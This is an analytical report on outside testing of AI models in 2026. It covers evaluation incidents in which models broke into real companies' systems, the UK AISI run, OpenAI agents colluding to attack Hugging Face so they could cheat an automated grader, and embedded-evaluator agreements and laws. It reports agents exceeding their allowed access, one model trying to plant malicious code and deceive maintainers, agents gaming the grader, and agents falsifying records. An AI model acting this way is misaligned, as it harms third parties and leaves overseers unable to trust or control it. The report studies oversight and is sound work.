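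Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Anthropic blamed this on a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one scenario, the fictional target Irregular had chosen shared its name with a real website.

Two of the three victims noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is harsh but fair, because Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's failure became public.

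Irregular then told its other customers. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it six days later. Meta said the same week that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company's systems, and blamed a configuration error by the testing firm, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*.

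Google took much longer to disclose its breaches. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google argued it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after it had entered real systems. The test's containment had failed, and other companies running similar tests could have learned from that.

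| Test | Who set it up | Who noticed | Time from first incident to developer's statement | What the developer blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days | Its models and its own safeguards |
| Anthropic | Anthropic wrote the prompt; Irregular supplied the environment | Anthropic | About three months | A misunderstanding with Irregular; later, its models too |
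| OpenAI, separate case | Irregular | Irregular | Date of incident not published | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular told Meta | Date of incident not published | Irregular's configuration error |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular told Google | About four months | Unintended internet access; it denied that the model was misaligned |

### Irregular's account

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers thought the company name they had invented was unused, but they had missed a little-known real domain. Irregular attributed the mistake to "human oversight".

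According to Irregular, models left the simulation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. This made the incidents hard to find in logs already full of simulated attacks. Irregular defended giving models some internet access in certain tests, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate them. It also conceded that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind.

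Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. A deadline this short gives a tester a strong reason to reuse an old set-up without checking it again. However, Irregular did not blame the deadline for the fault, which lasted for months, so a few extra days on any one job might not have exposed it.

Critics thought Irregular's account left out too much. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular never gave the total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the cases had one underlying cause and so were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Irregular's account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, since Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved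 a different fictional scenario.

Irregular wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not confirm its case until the following month. Irregular may have felt unable to reveal a customer's incident before the customer did. If so, a contracted tester's duty of confidentiality can keep the public from learning about harm to people outside the contract.

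### Dependence on one supplier

Irregular raised $80m in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450m, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. It is far smaller than its customers, but four of the largest American developers used it for the same kind of test, so one mistake in its set-up affected all four.

Sharing a tester also had an advantage. Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and OpenAI heard about its own case two days later. If there had been four separate testers, the other developers might have taken longer to look for problems.

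But when developers share a supplier, they can all lose a test at once. Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), so its customers all lost its more realistic tests. Dependence on one supplier can also mislead readers of system cards. If Irregular's set-up made models look weaker than they were, four developers could report similar reassuring results, and their agreement would be very weak evidence that the results were correct.

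### Does outsourcing divide responsibility?

In the Anthropic cases, each company controlled part of what went wrong. Anthropic trained the models, decided to test them without the usual safeguards, and wrote the prompt. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional target. Either could have checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the logs while they ran. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

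The two mistakes also made each other worse. An open internet connection would have been less dangerous if the prompt had told the models to stay off the internet. Instead, Anthropic had told them there was no connection, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Keeping a test in-house doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI controlled both the models and the environment in the Hugging Face case, but a warning from one team did not reach the people who needed it. That attack was also much larger than any known incident at Irregular. Large companies already have many internal boundaries where information can get lost, and outsourcing adds another.

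The developer should bear the main responsibility, whether it runs the test itself or hires a contractor. It makes the model, chooses to remove the safeguards, picks the contractor and can refuse to start until someone has checked the test environment. The contractor is responsible for building the environment properly, but hiring a contractor doesn't excuse the developer from checking it. Meta may be right that Irregular made the configuration error, but this doesn't explain why Meta failed to catch it.

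Anthropic came closest to accepting this position. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which gives its staff a reason to check work they might otherwise leave to a supplier. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed its models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. The later explanation is better because a misconfigured environment can explain how Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

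Customers can also push testers towards riskier designs. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder hacking test. He thought building it responsibly would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One developer dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. This is one tester's account, but it shows how a contractor that refuses a risk may lose work to one that accepts it.

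It is unclear who would be liable in court. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victims were considering legal action.

### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in July, although it has no commercial product to launch. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

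These rates are much higher than Irregular's, but the tests were too different for a fair comparison. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them how they were allowed to use it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all related runs within an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day. It blamed its own design choices and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also lacked monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

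Public funding did not make AISI's test environment any safer, but AISI disclosed its failure faster and in more detail than Irregular did. As a public body, it had no customers to wait for before making a statement.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who was working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

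They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat on the test.

#### Terms and scope

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

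The seven questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the attack, its plans to prevent another, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI's managers had acted responsibly. To judge that, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

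OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One gap they noted concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

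#### Six days and a million records

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would have given readers a less accurate account.

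No one could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule that out. Another company's model could have checked a sample, but OpenAI would then have had to share confidential material with a competitor.

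Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, apparently as small experiments. The investigators could not run tests on the main research model or search OpenAI's systems for themselves.

Mother Jones concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". The investigators called it brief in their title, and METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Still, outsiders rarely get to read so many unedited records of a company's failure, and the investigators published enough about their methods for readers to see where they might be wrong. OpenAI's later agreements with embedded evaluators could allow longer investigations.

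In August, Anthropic and AISI also planned to have METR, a small nonprofit, review their incidents. So developers that had depended on one company to run their tests were turning to a single organization to investigate what went wrong.

### What developers changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, which it also follows itself:

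- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Search the environment for weaknesses before the test, under close human supervision.
- Check that each task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks are more likely to look for a way around the rules.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access.
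- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

These practices address the faults that Anthropic found, but a tester with 48 hours can't do them all and still test the model as thoroughly as before. Anthropic will have to offer longer testing periods or accept less testing. Testers also need the model's written reasoning to monitor it properly, so developers now have a security reason to share it.

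OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it commissions outside tests, including how it identifies risky evaluations, when testers may use the internet, when they must stop and how quickly they must report an incident. For its own tests, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

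Google worked with Irregular to change the firm's testing processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to check repeatedly whether its invented names match real ones. AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives a model internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

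Most of these measures depend on developers and testers checking themselves. A contract could make the measures easier to enforce by naming the person who must verify the environment before the test, the person who monitors the test, and the person who tells any victims. It could also let the tester disclose an incident after a fixed number of days, even if the developer would rather wait.

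## What changes when outside evaluators work inside the company?

Outside testers usually receive a nearly finished model a few days before its release. Evaluators working inside the company could also watch training, read internal records and question the people who built the model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders do this. The effect depends on what the evaluators can see without asking and what they can publish afterwards.

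### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He proposed that all leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company follows its own safety practices and whether its models behave as intended.

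Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would do this too. He also used the phrase "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people in the field, and both companies needed to show that they were taking it seriously.

Other executives were more guarded. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that a company should not release a product if it isn't confident that the product is safe (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Huang's rule is sensible, but it relies on the company's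 own confidence, which outside evaluators are supposed to check.

"Employee-like access" is a loose standard. At most software companies, staff can search shared documents, read internal discussions and message colleagues without asking permission each time. An evaluator who can do the same can follow a lead to documents they wouldn't have known to request.

Even so, an employee's access has limits. The former OpenAI employee who complained that safety information was compartmentalised meant that it was kept from the company's own staff. Evaluators also need permission to tell the public what they find, which employees usually lack.

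### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 18 September. Accenture will supply them, and its AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. They will red-team models, assess alignment and test safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they will have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff.

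Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic wrote that the money would build capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture described it as investment in AI safety. Accenture's broader wording could cover safety work that either company would have paid for anyway. If the money all goes to evaluation, it is a very large sum for this field, at least $200m a year from each company, which is far more than METR's latest fundraising brought in.

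#### Who pays, and why

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, citing the importance and urgency of the work, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until such sources exist, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. In September it was discussing pilots that METR and other organisations would fund themselves.

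Trying several arrangements could help show how fees affect AI testing. For example, a paid evaluator and an unpaid one could examine the same claim about the same model with equal access, and readers could compare their reports. That would be better evidence than anyone has now, although the two reports could differ for reasons other than the fee.

METR has a policy of refusing AI companies' money, but this doesn't remove personal ties to people at the companies it evaluates. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among critics who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

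#### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it (Anthropic (2025)). A damaging report about Claude could therefore reduce demand for Accenture's own services.

On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, no leading AI developer should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture does not meet the condition about other business.

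Accenture's size partly offsets this conflict. It had revenue of about $70bn in its 2025 financial year and serves roughly 9,000 clients. It can therefore survive without Anthropic's fee, and it has more to lose than a small firm if someone catches it softening a report. Its clients would also suffer if Claude were unreliable, which gives Accenture a reason to find faults that affect business users.

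Anthropic says it chose Accenture partly because Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help evaluators notice when a model goes beyond a user's instructions or damages a company's files. It is much less useful for judging whether training taught a model to hide its intentions, or whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Accenture also has less commercial interest in those questions, so Anthropic needs other evaluators for them.

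#### What Anthropic had left open

Anthropic acknowledged in September that many details were unsettled and that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks and to publish details as the work began, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

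An evaluator embedded in several companies could compare their practices, which no company can easily do itself. But if Accenture did most of this work, several developers would depend on one supplier, as four of them did on Irregular.

Anthropic also said it would continue to train and release models while the evaluators worked, and that their presence would not reduce its responsibility for safety. The evaluators may see a bad decision earlier than an outsider would, but that does not give them the power to delay a release.

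### What OpenAI asked assessors to examine

OpenAI set out its plans on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two terms central to the plans. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that combines such claims to explain why the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must also include its assumptions, uncertainties and the remaining risk.

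A safety case for using a new model inside the company might rest on two claims: that the model doesn't try to evade its controls, and that monitoring software would catch it if it did. An assessor can test each claim separately, then check whether the conclusion still holds if one is false. If both claims rely on the same evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, a single flaw in that evidence could undermine both.

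The document lists four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is safety cases, where OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, and whether training methods reward deception or evasion of restrictions. Another is safeguards, which assessors would try to defeat with partial knowledge of how they work.

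An ordinary pre-release test can't show whether staff followed a rule in a safety case, because the answer is in the company's records.

Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and they may request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use the same day, but less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise, since publishing that sooner puts nobody at risk.

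According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had already tried embedding outside evaluators from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. Both organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, without disclosing OpenAI's redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

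On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes common protocols for settling the scope, working in a secure on-site environment, talking to employees, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

The individual terms differ a great deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms and OpenAI's descriptions of the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash in the table marks a term as unspecified; OpenAI may still have set one.

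| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question studied | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | What can a model's internal activity reveal about faults during training? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest RL run, including any that its own checks missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
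| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| Payment | Apollo's general policy is to charge a market fee | — | METR's general policy is to take no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
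| Approval of the assessor's staff | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Contact with employees | Approved employees | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | Its announcement gives no right to interview staff |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Route for disputes | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

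#### Questions that need inside evidence

Apollo is sending six people to test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

One strength of these claims is that they use different kinds of evidence. A model that recognises a test might behave well in Apollo's red-teaming, but it can't change the training data afterwards, and it may behave differently when staff give it real work. The claims also depend on one another. If models can subvert their instructions without revealing it in their reasoning, a clean record of internal use is much less reassuring. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so Apollo's work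 on detectability affects how far readers can trust the other claims.

Apollo's longer stay is an improvement. If all six people work full-time, four months gives them roughly 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo could use the extra time to build a new test after an odd result.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. A developer may rely on good scores from tests that would not have caught deception, and a review by specialists could show which scores deserve little weight. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests for comparison, but it has only six weeks, including the Christmas holidays. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

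METR's part was less definite when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only "preliminarily agreed" to the second, a test of its monitoring. In the first, METR would search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, set its own priorities within that run, and be able to experiment on saved versions of the model.

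OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. METR had written that its experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. With records from one run, METR could find misbehaviour that OpenAI had missed in that run, but it could not rule out worse misbehaviour in another.

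Goodfire's work is closer to a supplier's. OpenAI said its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they will use to fix faults and make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its main job is to help OpenAI improve its models, so it will give the public less of an independent check than Apollo or Transluce can.

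#### Conversations with employees

Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step OpenAI calls attestation. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that monitoring software was switched off for a week during training. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the gap in monitoring.

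Attestation can catch employees' mistakes, especially about another team's work, and it makes a statement harder for the company to disown later. But requiring it gives OpenAI a veto over facts that only its employees know, which are the facts an outsider most needs an insider to reveal.

The rule about unapproved employees may do more damage. An employee who thinks a manager ignored a safety warning is unlikely to tell Apollo if Apollo must first involve the company. California already accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. Letting staff talk to the assessors confidentially would help OpenAI answer that charge, and OpenAI could still require Apollo to check a claim before publishing it.

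Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. It seemed to her that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees.

#### What the assessors can publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on its other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

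These terms are better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when only an informal understanding protected its conclusions. Still, a company can easily dispute a finding published without its evidence. OpenAI may also have two motives for withholding evidence, since embarrassing documents are often confidential too.

Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, and can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It promises to list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how refusals affected its work. It also promises to document its working conditions under AEF-1, the testers' voluntary standard.

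Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it has access to at least one. This is the most serious restriction in its terms, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal-only model. If Transluce found the first signs of similar behaviour in another internal model, it couldn't publish them.

Transluce could still warn people in authority at OpenAI, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, first through OpenAI's management and then directly if that fails. This gives an outside tester a way around managers who dislike its findings. How much this helps depends on whether the committee acts, and the public may have no way of knowing if it doesn't.

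### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

The agreements give outsiders much more access than ordinary testers get, but not the access employees have. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. As OpenAI's partner, Transluce has little reason to understate its access, so its account is stronger evidence than a critic's opinion.

Von Arx objected in particular that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Before the Hugging Face attack, one team's warning did not reach the people who needed it. An assessor who could search staff messages might have found that warning. If the assessor could only interview approved people, they would have had to guess which team to ask about.

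Companies have reasons to protect these messages, which contain commercial plans and private matters. Staff might also write less candidly if outsiders could read everything. CNA reports that AI companies also worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which is a reasonable concern when the same organisations assess several developers. These risks justify controls on assessors' access to messages, but not necessarily a complete ban. OpenAI could let assessors search selected channels on its own computers, or have someone remove personal details from the results.

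OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. Almost any useful document about training contains intellectual property, so that exception could cover most of what Apollo needs. How much it limits Apollo's work depends on how often OpenAI uses it.

Mother Jones also criticised OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI denies infringing.) Some variation is sensible, because studying a training run requires different records from studying a set of tests. Rules on publication or interviews have less reason to vary between assessors.

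#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learns. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing its key safety claims.

The lack of standards is real, as Anthropic also acknowledged. It explains why OpenAI started with pilots, but not why the pilots differ from what Altman promised. He set his own standard, which was access like an employee's, and METR's October proposal described what that would mean for one kind of assessment. OpenAI could reasonably say that it needs time to reach that level safely. It would then help if OpenAI published a date for reaching it, or a list of what it will add next.

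OpenAI's stated reason for the programme may explain the difference. According to ITPro, OpenAI wrote that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and worries that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment. He also thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in four capable organisations. Both points are fair. Four narrow assessments can fulfil a promise of independent assessment but not one of employee-like access.

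#### How much does reporting a refusal help?

If assessors have the right to report refusals, readers can see where a company limited the assessment. If Transluce asks OpenAI for records of a failed test and OpenAI refuses, Transluce can say so, and readers can treat the related conclusion with caution. Several refusals on the same subject would suggest that someone should investigate it next.

The right to report refusals is weaker than it seems because an assessor can only report being refused something it asked for. It won't ask for documents it doesn't know about, and it may avoid requests that seem certain to annoy the company. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A complete list of its requests would at least show readers whether it had asked for very little.

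Evaluators who work in the same building for months may also become friendly with the staff they assess. That can help, since people explain more to someone they trust. But it's harder to publish a harsh judgement of people you have lunch with every day. Sending some new evaluators for each assessment would reduce this problem, although they would need time to learn the company's systems.

### Who now makes the five decisions?

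Working inside a company does not make a tester independent of it. Readers can use the five questions from the opening section to judge how much control the developers have kept.

| Question | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's four agreements | Has control moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | No |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, and METR's policy forbids it | Not because of embedding |
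| Who sets the scope? | Open in September | OpenAI, but METR would set priorities within one training run | Slightly, for METR |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, but Transluce can report refusals | No, but outsiders can see more of the decisions |
| Who decides on publication? | Open in September | Apollo and Transluce write their reports, and OpenAI can redact them | Partly |

All the embedded evaluators are still second-party testers, whether or not they take a fee. OpenAI's control has grown in one respect, because it now approves the people Transluce sends. OpenAI needs to screen people who will work with sensitive systems, but it could use the same power to keep out someone whose questions it dislikes. Transluce's terms allow screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so a rejection for any other reason would be hard to defend.

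The rules on publication have changed the most. Apollo's agreement now bars OpenAI from redacting a conclusion simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo and Transluce still can't publish everything they learn, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps some of the most important findings from the public.

Embedding evaluators also makes testing less tied to release dates. METR designed its study of four companies' internal models to be repeated periodically, regardless of launches, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI are not tied to one model's release either. This gives evaluators more time to fix a test or investigate a strange result, but no launch has to wait for their report. Nothing in Transluce's published terms would let it halt a training run or delay a model, so if it finds something serious, OpenAI's managers and the board committee will decide what to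 do.

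## Which laws and funding schemes would change who picks and pays the tester?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and controlled most of the terms. A law could take that choice away from developers, but the main American laws passed so far don't. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but each developer will hire its own auditor.

### What the rules require

A dash in the table means the rule requires no outside testing. The FRONTIER Act is a bill before the US Congress. An IVO (independent verification organisation) is a testing body that a government has licensed or approved.

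| Rule | Does it require outside testing? | Who chooses the tester? | What does independence mean? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, if they can find a qualified tester | The company | An external, independent assessor | In use |
| California SB 53 | No | — | — | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | — | — | From January 2027 |
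| California SB 813 | No | — | An IVO must show the state that it is independent | IVOs need state approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | — | — | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The company | "Financially independent" of developers | From January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes, every year | The company | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Within a year of becoming law |
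| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes, with a report at least every six months | The company, from licensed IVOs | The government finds the IVO independent of the AI industry | A year after the first IVO is licensed |
| White House Accord | Only as a voluntary promise | The company, in OpenAI's case | — | Signed September 2026 |

#### The European code

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign must undergo independent outside evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

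The exception for companies that can't find an assessor is sensible while testers are scarce. But the company does the searching and saves time and money if the search fails. The code also has criteria for calling a new model "similarly safe" to an earlier one, so that a small change doesn't require a full outside review. The company also has an interest in its new model being judged similarly safe.

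#### California, New York and Connecticut

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish how they assess and manage serious risks and to report incidents. Neither requires an annual outside audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

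California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, regulates testers instead of developers. A tester can become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors.

Developers may still want an IVO's approval if it benefits them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot in Connecticut, where the state can select up to five IVOs and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to be tested, but also to look for the most lenient IVO.

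#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 to police their own AI development. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No one can enforce it in court. OpenAI chose the four organisations whose assessments it presents as part of its commitments, so the accord has not changed who picks OpenAI's testers. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

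### A duty to be audited in Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

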